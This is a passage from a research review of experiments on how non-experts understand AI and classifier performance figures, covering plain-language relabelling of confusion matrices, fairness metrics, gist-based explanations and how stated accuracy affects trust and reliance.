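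In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2018) had 18 people think aloud while they worked through 15 tasks about classifiers. Six worked in machine learning, six used mathematics in their jobs, and six did neither. Twelve had difficulty with "true positive" and related terms, including some of the machine-learning practitioners. One participant decided that false negatives were not errors, because "false" and "negative" seemed to belong together. A self-taught practitioner said that "Clients only ask for accuracy" but couldn't remember how to calculate it.

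In their second study, Shen and colleagues tested whether replacing the technical terms with descriptions of the case helps people understand. They recruited 483 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, excluding anyone who had heard of confusion matrices. Each person saw one of five displays and earned a bonus for correct answers. The displays were the standard matrix, the same matrix with labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" in place of "positive", and a flow chart, a bar chart and a tree diagram that all used the new labels. The table shows the average number of correct answers for each display and how strongly people agreed that it was easy to understand.

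| Display | Comprehension (of 4) | Comparison (of 4) | Simulation (of 3) | Total (of 11) | Felt easy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with new labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 | 4.76 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Tree diagram | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 | 5.05 |

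The new labels alone added 1.54 correct answers, raising the share correct from 60% to 74%. They also made the matrix feel 2.2 points easier on the seven-point scale.

More than half of the gain came from the comprehension questions, whose wording was close to that of the new labels. One asked, for instance, how many defendants "were labeled high risk but did not re-offend". People with the standard matrix first had to translate this into the matrix's terms. Judges would have to do the same, since they think about re-offending and not about positives, so the gain is real. But the new labels may not help readers work out percentages. On the comparison questions, two of which asked for percentages in opposite directions, they added only 0.23 correct answers, which could have been chance.

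Evaluators can replace "false positives" with "harmless requests blocked by mistake" in a few minutes. This is probably the easiest improvement tested on lay readers of AI results.

### Arrows, bars and curves

The flow chart had arrows leading from the program's prediction to what the defendants later did. Its readers gave 0.73 more correct answers than readers of the relabelled matrix, mainly on the comparison and simulation questions. Neither the bar chart nor the tree diagram significantly improved overall scores, although the bar chart helped a little with the simulation questions.

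The evidence for the flow chart is weaker than the evidence for plain labels. The flow chart's lead, which has a standard error of 0.33, is significant by the usual test but not by the stricter one that many statisticians apply when a study makes three comparisons. When Shen and colleagues compared the charts directly, the flow chart did better than the tree diagram, but they found no significant difference between it and the bar chart. An evaluator who already has a clear bar chart has little reason to replace it with a flow chart.

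Readers of the flow chart also didn't find it easier. They rated it slightly lower than the relabelled matrix, though the difference may be due to chance. Shen and colleagues think this was because the format was unfamiliar, and one participant wrote that a table would have been a lot easier to read. A developer who chose the format that test readers found clearest would have rejected the flow chart, even though it produced the most correct answers. In Hsee's experiment with CD changers, too, people's ratings of their own understanding didn't reflect most of the benefit.

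Many classifiers give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a chosen cut-off. A confusion matrix describes the classifier at one cut-off. Specialists often show all the possible cut-offs at once with an ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The height of each point on the curve is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches at one cut-off, and its distance from the left is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The filter in the example would be at 90% up and 9% across. With a lower cut-off, it would catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones, so the point would move up and to the right. A filter that flagged requests at random would lie on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

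The curve leaves out how common harmful requests are, so a buyer can't tell from it what share of the alarms will be correct.

Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues compared ROC curves and confusion matrices with their own simplified bar chart, Classee. For the request filter, Classee would have one bar for the 10 harmful requests and another for the 990 harmless ones. A horizontal line across both bars would separate flagged requests, above, from the rest, below, and colours would distinguish correct answers from errors. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman had argued in an earlier poster, *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users*, that counts are more tangible than rates and also show how many cases the test included.

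Each participant used only one of the three displays. All but one of the participants with a confusion matrix mixed up false positives and false negatives because they forgot whether the rows or the columns showed the true class. All but one of those with ROC curves had to keep returning to the formulas, and only people trained in machine learning or mathematics were comfortable reading the curve by eye. Some mistook the rates for numbers of errors. One task could not be answered from the ROC curves, and some participants did not notice. People with the bar charts rarely gave wrong answers once they were used to them, and the non-experts were more confident than they had expected to be.

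These results are weak evidence, because only two of the six non-technical participants used each display. The researchers were also testing their own chart, didn't publish scores, and describe the study as preparation for possible quantitative studies. The larger experiment by Shen and colleagues, with roughly 100 people for each display, used a different bar chart, so its modest result doesn't refute these findings, but it suggests that a bar chart adds less once the matrix has plain labels. A bar chart would also suit the request filter poorly, because on a scale that fits 901 harmless requests, the one harmful request that got through would be almost invisible.

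After seeing all three displays, most of the 18 participants preferred the bar chart. Several machine-learning practitioners still preferred the confusion matrix or ROC curve they already knew. One said that the bar chart offered more insight but that an ROC curve could be read "in a glimpse". People who write evaluation reports are likely to share the practitioners' preference, and may publish the format they can read most quickly.

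### Fairness rules in plain words

Plain wording may not be enough when the measure itself is unfamiliar. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested measures that compare how an algorithm treats two groups. They presented each one as a rule that a hiring manager must follow:

- Under demographic parity, men and women must receive job offers in proportion to their numbers among the applicants.
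- Equal opportunity has two versions. In one, the manager must turn down equal shares of the qualified men and the qualified women (equal false negative rates). In the other, equal shares of the unqualified men and women must receive offers (equal false positive rates).
- Equalized odds requires both of these at once.

Participants read a rule without any technical terms and answered nine questions about it. One was whether the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In the first study, 147 adults read about demographic parity and averaged 6.2 correct answers. In the second, 349 adults each read one of the four rules, this time with pictures, and averaged 53%. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because Saha and colleagues dropped questions from the second study that didn't fit with the others. But seven of the nine original questions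 had only two possible answers, so 53% is not far above what people would score by guessing.

The rule about false negatives was the hardest to understand, with scores 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity. Those scores come from only four questions, though, and the questions didn't measure understanding very consistently. Several participants wrote that they didn't see why anyone would turn down qualified applicants at all. The rule could instead be worded as requiring that equal shares of qualified men and women receive offers, which is mathematically identical and might have confused fewer people.

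Participants were poor judges of their own understanding, so evaluators can't rely on readers to say when they don't understand. In the first study, people who felt more confident that they could apply the rule tended to score higher. In the second, Saha and colleagues found no relationship, even though the typical participant agreed with the statement "I am confident I know how to apply the award rule".

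In the first study, 57 of the 146 people who answered the question said they had relied wholly or partly on their own ideas of the right decision, rather than only on the rule they had read. They averaged fewer than 5 correct answers, compared with 7.1 among people who applied only the rule. Officials could similarly read a word like "accuracy" or "safe" in the sense they already know instead of the sense the report gives it.

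Participants who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. This relationship was very weak in the second study, but it is a reason not to take a committee's approval of a metric as a sign that its members understand it. Education made more difference, with people who had a bachelor's degree scoring 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Officials and managers may therefore do better than these averages suggest.

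### Error rates and margins of error

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report a more encouraging result in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations of AI systems. They interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined using AI to price a house, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car or study birds for an exam. They looked at cards with different kinds of information about the AI, including its performance.

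Almost all participants understood an error rate when the AI sorted things into classes, such as species of bird. Many had difficulty with a margin of error, which described how far the AI's estimate of a number, such as a house price, might be from the true value. One participant objected that "not everyone is familiar with statistics, like mean error".

Shen and colleagues' readers struggled far more with classification errors than Jin and colleagues' participants did, but the tasks were different. Jin and colleagues explained the cards in person, answered questions, and judged from the conversation whether someone had understood. Understanding an error rate in that setting requires knowing only that the AI is sometimes wrong and roughly how often. Readers of a confusion matrix have to distinguish two kinds of error and choose the right total to divide by.

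The house-price card also gave a range, from $638,000 to $662,000, to express the AI's uncertainty. One participant treated it as room for bargaining, planning to ask for the higher price to make more money or the lower one to sell quickly. That may be sensible for a house, but someone choosing an AI model who read a benchmark range of 76.5% to 83.5% the same way might think that the model scores 83.5% on a good day, or would with a better configuration. The range actually reflects the chance selection of test questions. Jin and colleagues didn't test this kind of interval, so their result shows only that many people found a related idea hard.

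### What a quiz leaves out

Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk are paid to answer and have less at stake than a hospital manager, who also knows the field and can ask a colleague. Sessions in Shen and colleagues' experiment lasted about seven minutes on average, though a manager may spend even less time on the page. Toma and Bell's federal officials had the same weakness as the public, but to a lesser degree. This suggests that crowdworkers' scores can roughly indicate which problems officials will have but are a poor guide to how many officials will have them.

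These quiz scores also don't show how many readers would think of the questions on their own. A reader who is asked what share of the alarms are correct can find the two numbers and divide, but a buyer who sees "91% accurate" has to think of that question first.

Even the simulation questions differ from the decision a judge faces. They all concerned a new defendant "who we already know will not re-offend", but a judge can't know that. The judge sees the label and wants to know how often people with that label re-offend. One of the comparison questions came close to covering this, but Shen and colleagues published only the total for each level of question. Their simulation questions are better suited to public debate about whether an algorithm treats groups equally, which is one of the uses they had in mind.

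Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues gave people tasks closer to real choices, such as setting a cut-off. Participants soon asked what each kind of error would lead to and whether the test data resembled the cases they would meet later, which none of the charts showed. One complained of having "No guidance on how to make the tradeoff". Someone could therefore answer all 11 of Shen and colleagues' questions correctly and still be unsure how to interpret the results, because they wouldn't know what the errors would lead to or where the test cases came from.

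Some decisions have no correct answer, so a quiz cannot score them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes how people used an interactive leaderboard to choose a language model. One participant saw that a model was bad at comparing decimal numbers but gave this little weight, because "students can probably handle that on their own". The participant used the result well, and a factual question about the score would not have captured that.

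None of these experiments had a group that decided without any performance figures, so they don't test Schwartz and Waters' claim about low-context numbers.

### Language models and agents

Much of this research still applies to request filters, face recognition and other systems with two possible answers. Benchmark scores for language models and success rates for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) are different kinds of numbers. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026, mostly among computer-science preprints, found no experiments on whether lay people understand language-model benchmarks, safety scores or agents' success rates, though it covered agents' success rates less thoroughly.

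Some recent studies come close to testing whether lay readers understand AI performance measures. *PatchLens* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two teaching tools and tested what they had learned about how language models produce text. One aim was to teach the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which would help anyone reading an evaluation, but the test didn't cover evaluation results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 16 people about labels for image-recognition models, but everyone who applied to take part had some understanding of AI, and 11 of those interviewed had trained models on their own data. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) included ordinary people as well as developers and compliance experts, but its card describes the risks and benefits of using an AI system rather than its performance.

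Other recent papers state that lay people can't interpret benchmarks. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) write in *GardenBench* that interpreting benchmarks has become increasingly difficult for the general public, citing an argument from a paper on legal benchmarks. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) has more direct evidence from interviews with City of Amsterdam staff, who widely considered raw scores uninterpretable. But Saha and colleagues' second study found no link between participants' confidence and their scores, so people's reports of confusion can't replace a test.

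Newer results also raise questions that a confusion matrix doesn't. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a finding that an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs. Suppose an office wants an agent to prepare the same report every week and reads that it has a "60% success rate". One reader might think the agent can reliably do six out of ten kinds of task. Another might think every task has a 60% chance of success each time, which would make the chance of eight good reports in a row 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. The reported 25% lies between 60% and 1.7%, so some tasks succeed much more reliably than others.

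Researchers could adapt the three levels of question to this case by asking readers how many tasks the agent completed, how its success rate on one run compares with its rate on eight, and how likely it is to prepare the report correctly for the next eight weeks. They could then ask whether readers would let the agent send the report unchecked.

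## Experiments that add the bottom-line meaning

Plain labels and flow charts help readers find the right number in a table, but readers still have to work out what it means for their decision. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that they will decide better if someone also gives them that meaning. Lydia Gleaves and Broniatowski tested this in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*. Their experiment is probably the closest existing test of Schwartz and Waters' claim about low-context numbers, but it used an automated tool that tracks web links, so the numbers described links, not an AI system's performance.

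### Two tutorials for one tool

The tool, Information Tracer, shows how a link has spread across social media. It is meant to help users recognise coordinated misinformation campaigns, in which organisers make a story look more popular than it is, often by using automated accounts. Three of its metrics are supposed to indicate such a campaign: a "breakout" score for how many platforms the link has spread to, the average number of tweets per user who shared it, and the share of tweets from the most active 10% of users.

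In the summer of 2021, 240 workers on Mechanical Turk completed the study. Gleaves and Broniatowski excluded those who failed attention checks or didn't finish the tutorial, which left 205. Everyone was given a tutorial on how the tool calculates its metrics. The tutorial defined the breakout score as the "number of other social media platforms with links pointing to the original post" and gave examples of links that would score 0, 1 and 2. It gave no guidance on deciding whether a link belonged to a campaign.

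About half the participants, chosen at random, then read a second tutorial called "The Bottom Line". They learned that a high breakout score "might indicate a coordinated misinformation campaign", because a link on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people. They also learned that most links score 1 or lower.

Each participant then used the tool to examine one of three links. All three led to articles containing COVID-19 misinformation, so the only question was whether someone had coordinated their spread. Gleaves and Broniatowski labelled each link by comparing its metrics with average values, which the tool showed to both groups.

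| Link | Breakout score | Tweets per user | Tweets from the most active 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely coordinated | 2 | 1.11 | 19.51% |
| Possibly coordinated | 3 | 1.08 | 16.78% |
| Not coordinated | 1 | 1.00 | 11.11% |

The first link was above average on all three metrics, and the last wasn't above average on any of them. The middle link was well above average on the breakout score but not on the other two metrics.

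### A wider gap between the links

Participants rated eight statements, such as "This URL shows evidence of coordinated posting", from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The next table gives the average ratings, calculated from Gleaves and Broniatowski's published coefficients. A higher rating means participants were more inclined to see a campaign.

| Link | Without the bottom line | With the bottom line | Difference |
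|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 | +0.44 |
| Possibly coordinated | 0.01 | 0.44 | +0.43 |
| Not coordinated | −0.86 | −1.43 | −0.57 |

The second tutorial had no significant overall effect on the ratings (p = 0.55), which is unsurprising because a good explanation should raise some ratings and lower others. More importantly, its effect depended on the link (F(2,199) = 3.74, p = 0.03). The definitely coordinated link scored about 1 point higher than the uncoordinated one without the bottom line, and about 2 points higher with it.

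The effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.04), accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the link and the tutorial didn't explain separately. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant for any single link. The p-values were 0.42, 0.67 and 0.70 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the largest difference, for the uncoordinated link, narrowly missed significance even without the correction (p = 0.06). The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the bottom line made the ratings of different links differ more, but it can't show how much the bottom line changed the rating of any one link.

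Gleaves and Broniatowski conclude that the metrics "were not very helpful without an explanation of their gist". Their data support a less negative conclusion, because people who had only the first tutorial still rated the uncoordinated link significantly lower than each of the other two (p = 0.04 and p = 0.01). These people also saw the average values on the screen, and Hsee's experiments suggest that reference points like these do much to help people judge a number. Both groups saw the numbers with some context, so the experiment doesn't test how readers interpret a figure without any.

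### The link with mixed evidence

The possibly coordinated link matters most for evaluators because its metrics disagreed, as test results often do. One metric pointed to a campaign and two didn't, so a sensible rating was presumably near zero. People averaged 0.01 without the bottom line and 0.44 with it. If the shift is real, the bottom line made readers less accurate about this link but more accurate about the other two.

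The difference could easily be chance. An average of 0.01 is also weak evidence of good judgement, because people who have no idea tend to choose the middle of a scale, as Hsee's students did when they rated Jane's exam score without context. Their ratings would look the same as those of people who understood that the evidence was mixed.

It's clearer that the bottom line didn't help people distinguish the mixed case from the strong one, since the two links were 0.15 points apart in both groups. Gleaves and Broniatowski see this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, in which people first sort things into "none" and "some". A link that is possibly part of a campaign and one that definitely is both count as "some".

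This finding supports the theory, but it creates a problem for anyone writing a bottom line on an uncertain evaluation. Suppose an evaluator runs three tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the model exceeds the usual range on one of them. The evaluator writes that the result "might indicate a dangerous capability". This is accurate, but readers may treat the model much like one that exceeded the range on all three tests. That matters little to a regulator who only has to decide whether to order another test, but a regulator deciding whether to block the model's release needs to tell the two cases apart.

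A different wording could have the opposite effect on readers. Gleaves and Broniatowski discuss scores from 0 to 100 for the credibility of news sites. Sites that occasionally distort the truth often score above 50, which readers may take to mean "mostly credible". The researchers suggest that "possibly not credible" would make people more wary. Both phrases fit the same score, so the writer decides which category to put the site in. An evaluator could instead write that the tests disagree and name the further test that would resolve the disagreement, but Gleaves and Broniatowski didn't try that kind of bottom line.

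A wrong bottom line may also hurt decisions more than a right one helps. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which lay people diagnosed illnesses using a language model. The model's explanations improved their accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If bottom lines on evaluations had the same effects, and mistakes in either direction were equally harmful, they would have to be right about 62% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. Physicians in the study kept their accuracy even when the model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, but a procurement officer reading about a benchmark is in the same position as the lay people.

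### Meaning or missing information

The people who read the bottom line also read more text, and Gleaves and Broniatowski couldn't measure how long anyone spent reading. They point out that tiredness can't explain why the other group did worse, because that group had less to read. But going over the same metrics a second time may have helped people, whatever the added text said.

A more serious problem is that the bottom line contained facts the other group never saw, although the paper's abstract describes the two groups as having the same information in different forms. The first tutorial didn't explain that a high score points towards a campaign, and readers can hardly use a metric without knowing what a high score means. The second tutorial stated this, explained why, and gave a typical value. Readers may have improved because they learned these facts, whether or not the tutorial phrased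 them as a gist. Hsee, by contrast, always told his participants which direction was better, even in the groups with the least context.

A third group could have settled this by reading a tutorial as long as the other two combined, which gave the typical scores of campaigns and of ordinary links but left readers to draw the conclusion. If that group did as well as the readers of "The Bottom Line", evaluators could focus on supplying the missing facts and worry less about phrasing.

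The scoring also favoured the bottom line. Gleaves and Broniatowski derived the right answers from the tool's metrics, and the second tutorial taught people to read the metrics in the same way. Nobody knew whether organisers had coordinated the spread of these links. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn the designers' interpretation in a few minutes, but it doesn't show whether that interpretation is true, which is what a buyer of the tool would care about.

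Each participant judged one link, and the experiment used only one link of each type. The articles ranged from religion to international news, so their content may have influenced how suspicious people were. The paper's main analysis can't show whether the bottom line would have the same effect on three other links. Researchers would need to test many links of each type, just as a test of evaluation reports would need many reports.

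Some participants may also not have been paying attention. Gleaves and Broniatowski asked participants to copy the three metrics from the screen, and on average they got 76% right. The spread of the scores suggests that most people copied all three correctly and roughly a quarter got nearly everything wrong. If that quarter wasn't paying attention, the bottom line may have helped the rest more than the averages show. The result held after controlling for whether people had reported the numbers correctly (p = 0.02), so misread figures probably don't explain it.

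### The same notes in two forms

A newer experiment comes closer to separating the form of a message from its content. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, built an assistant that summarised people's own notes while they chose between two options. In their main study, 54 people uncovered information about fictional options one piece at a time. They lost 3 points for each piece they uncovered and gained 50 for choosing the better option. One group could ask for gist summaries, which condensed the notes to their essential meaning. Another could ask for verbatim summaries, which kept the details, and a third had no assistant.

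People given a gist or verbatim summary chose the better option more often than people given no summary, by roughly 18 percentage points. The two types differed by only about 1 point overall (t = −0.17). Gist summaries did better when important and unimportant information came in random order. Since the overall results were nearly equal, verbatim summaries must have done somewhat better when the information followed a pattern. An earlier experiment, also with 54 people, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two types.

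Gist summaries made people more confident than verbatim ones did, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, but across all orders of information they did not make people more accurate. In the same study, more confident people tended to earn fewer points (r = −0.42), though this is only a correlation. An evaluator who asked managers whether a bottom line made them surer of their choice could therefore hear that it did without learning whether they chose well.

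With only 18 people per group, Quan and Chin could have missed a moderate difference. Their gist summaries were also only as good as the underlying notes, and the language model that wrote the summaries (GPT-4o mini) had no information about which facts were important. An expert who writes the bottom line of an evaluation can add knowledge that the reader lacks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how useful expert interpretation is, but it suggests that shortening the same information to its main point isn't enough to improve decisions in general.

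### Measuring whether an output makes sense

Broniatowski argues that interpretability (what an output means) is separate from explainability (how it came about). If so, a longer methods section could make people feel they know how an evaluator got a score without helping them use the score.

*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) was a first attempt to measure them separately. The researchers recruited 86 people, including specialists in botany and counter-terrorism, to try out prototype systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Half of them (43) completed at least one test and a long questionnaire. The researchers then analyzed the questionnaire answers using factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike.

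Statements such as "The system's results make sense to me" fell into one group, and statements such as "The system allowed me to see how it made predictions" fell into another. Scores on the two groups were only moderately correlated (r = 0.33). But 43 people are very few for sorting 39 statements into groups, and one statement, about whether users could explain the reasoning behind the predictions, belonged almost equally to both.

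The larger experiment with Information Tracer used shortened versions of these scales, which correlated at 0.74, or about 0.8 after allowing for their imprecision. Gleaves and Broniatowski still describe the two as related but distinct. However, interpretability also correlated at 0.73 with a scale for whether the tool offered new insights, so many people may have liked or disliked the tool and answered every question accordingly. The distinction remains useful for deciding what to put in a report, but these questionnaires are weak evidence that readers experience it.

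The bottom line didn't significantly increase how interpretable people found the output (p = 0.11). In an analysis that Gleaves and Broniatowski added afterwards, people who found the output more interpretable distinguished better between the links, beyond the effect of the tutorial. The largest difference was for the uncoordinated link, which people rated 0.27 points lower for each extra point of perceived interpretability. They rated the definitely coordinated link 0.11 points higher and the ambiguous one practically the same.

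Self-reported experience was a worse guide. People who claimed more experience with data science rated their own mathematical ability higher, but scored lower on a numeracy test and copied fewer of the metrics correctly (r = −0.56 for both). Some crowdworkers may have ticked every box to look qualified, so the pattern may be weaker among real analysts. Still, evaluators who offer a simple and a technical version of a report shouldn't choose which one to give readers based on how those readers describe their own expertise.

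A later design relies less on self-reports. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues presented it in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, at SERC's September 2023 *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop* on AI and systems engineering, but hadn't yet piloted it. Medical students and doctors would decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to eight hypothetical emergency patients, with advice from one of two simple statistical models. In some cases, the model, the official guideline and an experienced doctor's gist would give different recommendations.

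Some participants would read a literal description of the model, some a bottom line from the viewpoint of computer science, and some a bottom line from that of a clinician. A control group would have no model. The researchers planned to record participants' decisions, which gists they agreed with, and whether they felt they understood. They note that self-ratings can't reveal a misinterpretation.

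Comparing the two bottom lines is the most valuable part of the plan. In an AI evaluation, too, the person who built the benchmark and someone who knows the reader's work might write quite different summaries. Broniatowski and colleagues also propose measuring how often people agree with a model, which they expect to happen more when people find the model interpretable. But agreement is an improvement only when the model is right. They recognise this elsewhere, predicting that people with a poor grasp of the gist will defer to the model even when it is wrong.

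### Gist-based aids in medicine

Medical researchers have built more ambitious aids on the same theory. BRCA Gist is an online tutor about genetic testing for breast cancer risk, which many healthy women consider. Animated characters present the main points, such as how rare the relevant mutations are, and ask the user to explain them in her own words. Christopher Wolfe, Reyna and colleagues tested it with 410 undergraduate women in two experiments, reported in *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intelligent Tutoring System for Communicating Genetic Risk of Breast Cancer* (2015). Each woman used the tutor, read similar material from the US National Cancer Institute's website, or did an unrelated tutorial.

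| | Unrelated tutorial | Institute's web pages | BRCA Gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct | 54–56% | 65% and 70% | 75% and 77% |
| Recommended testing for women without risk factors | 50% in both experiments | 32% (second experiment) | 24% and 19% |

The second row is more impressive because it concerns a decision. Women who had used the tutor were less than half as likely as those in the control group to recommend a test to someone who didn't need it. The web pages also contained the relevant facts, so the comparison with them is fairer than the one with Information Tracer.

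The tutor's lead over the web pages was smaller when people judged how much genetic risk a particular woman faced. The tutor group got 61% correct, the web-page group 56% and the control group 48%. The tutor also differed from the pages in more than its emphasis on gist. It had people explain things in their own words, which helps them learn whatever the theory behind the lesson. An evaluator who adds a sentence at the top of a report shouldn't expect the benefits of an interactive course.

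Cozmuta and colleagues (2018), a team that included Reyna and the rheumatologist Liana Fraenkel, studied icon arrays, which are grids of symbols showing how many people in a group a treatment helps or harms. This format is closer to what an evaluator could print. According to Gleaves and Broniatowski's summary, icon arrays increased patients' willingness to take a new medicine most when they included the gist of its risks and benefits, especially among patients with low numeracy.

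Greater willingness is a good result only for patients who would benefit from the medicine. BRCA Gist made women less interested in a test that most of them didn't need, and its designers counted that as success. Researchers can make both judgements because they know from medical evidence which choice is usually better. For an AI product, that evidence often doesn't exist when the buyer has to choose. If adding a bottom line doubled the number of offices adopting a chatbot, it might have helped buyers understand the evaluation results, or it might only have persuaded them to buy.

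It's also uncertain why such aids help people who are bad with numbers. Hibbard and Peters (2003) found that highlighting the meaning of health information improved less numerate people's comprehension and decisions, and explained that it did so by reducing mental effort. Gleaves and Broniatowski disagree, arguing that gist is a different way of representing information and not just an easier one. The two explanations can call for different reports. Cutting half of the metrics could help if effort is the obstacle, but it wouldn't help readers who don't know what the results mean.

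Most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the theory. Reyna co-wrote the studies of BRCA Gist and icon arrays, and Broniatowski, who formalised the theory with her, co-wrote those on Information Tracer and its pilot. The exceptions, Quan and Chin at the University of Illinois, found the least support for gist over detail. With so few people in each group, though, this may be a coincidence.

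Reyna and Brainerd concluded in a 2023 review of numeracy research that gist training carries over to new situations and has longer-lasting benefits for decisions. This could be the best argument for including a bottom line in an evaluation report, because an official may read the report in March and decide on the budget in June, after forgetting the exact score. But in the experiments by Gleaves and Broniatowski and by Quan and Chin, participants made their judgements in the same session in which they saw the information, so these experiments didn't test whether the benefit lasts.

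## Experiments on stated accuracy, trust and reliance

A reader can understand what "90% accurate" means and still use a system badly, for instance by accepting its advice when it is wrong. Comprehension quizzes don't detect this. Other experiments come closer to measuring it by having people make a series of decisions with advice from an AI system and telling some of them how accurate it is. Most participants are crowdworkers who judge one case at a time, as a loan officer does, so the results apply more directly to people who use an AI product than to the manager who buys it.

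### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish between trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, which researchers often mix up. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which people follow the system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

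Measuring only how often people agree with an AI system doesn't show whether they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two employees each accept its advice 80 times, a rate that matches its accuracy. The first accepts the 80 correct answers and overrules the 20 wrong ones, and so gets all 100 questions right. The second accepts all 20 wrong answers and overrules 20 correct ones, and so gets 60 right, 20 fewer than by accepting everything.

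Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Attempts to improve it succeeded in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. The studies tested many kinds of help besides accuracy figures, but the results suggest that giving people more information about an AI system often doesn't improve their decisions.

Questionnaires can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 people played a game in which they drilled for oil with advice from a system whose accuracy varied. Players followed the advice to a degree that matched its accuracy, but their answers in the exit survey depended less on how accurate it was. They could quickly learn which advice was good because they saw the oil yield after every click, which is faster feedback than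 most offices get.

### Before and after people see the system work

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 crowdworkers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, while the rest were given no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

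People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who read 60%, 70% or no figure. The effect was small. The stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model, and 6.1% in how often they switched to its answer after initially disagreeing. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

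After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and learned that the model had got 16 right. In the second half, the model's stated accuracy accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% of the variation in switching.

Yin and colleagues then ran an experiment with 757 people in which the model got either 11 or all 20 of the first-half cases right. People who had seen it get 11 right followed it about equally often whether they had read that its accuracy was 60% or 90% (p = 0.51). Among people who had seen a perfect score, those who had read 90% still followed it more. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. This time the stated accuracy affected how often people followed the model even after a poor first half, perhaps because the two figures were further apart.

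Participants were right to lose trust in the 90% figure after seeing 11 correct answers out of 20. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 randomly chosen cases right less than once in 10,000 tries, so the figure evidently didn't apply to these cases. But such a model would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so a buyer who sees 80% accuracy in a 20-case trial of a product advertised at 90% has little reason to think the vendor was wrong.

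People also seemed to compare the model's performance with their own. In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after seeing both scores, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, however, and it didn't hold for people who had read 90% and then seen 55%. They didn't follow the model significantly more, even if their own score was lower still. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model for it, which a buyer could do by giving staff a sample of the test questions.

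These experiments measured agreement, switching and self-reported trust, but didn't report whether people's final predictions improved. In the first experiment, nearly everyone would have done better by following the model more often. In the second, people who read that the model was 90% accurate followed it more often even when it was right only 55% of the time, until they saw its results.

Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to procurement, in which Kennedy and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Participants mostly looked at the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data was relevant, which they needed to know to judge whether the results applied. The Brazilian mayors similarly ignored which country a study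 came from.

### Numbers that reassure and numbers that warn

Telling people a system's accuracy can make them trust it more, even when it is no more accurate than a coin flip. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on detecting deception. People trusted the machine's predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the 50% figure as a frequency lowered their trust to almost the same level as giving no figure.

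Readers may have taken the existence of a measurement as a good sign, without considering what the number meant. But the effect isn't consistent. In a later experiment on deception, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase trust.

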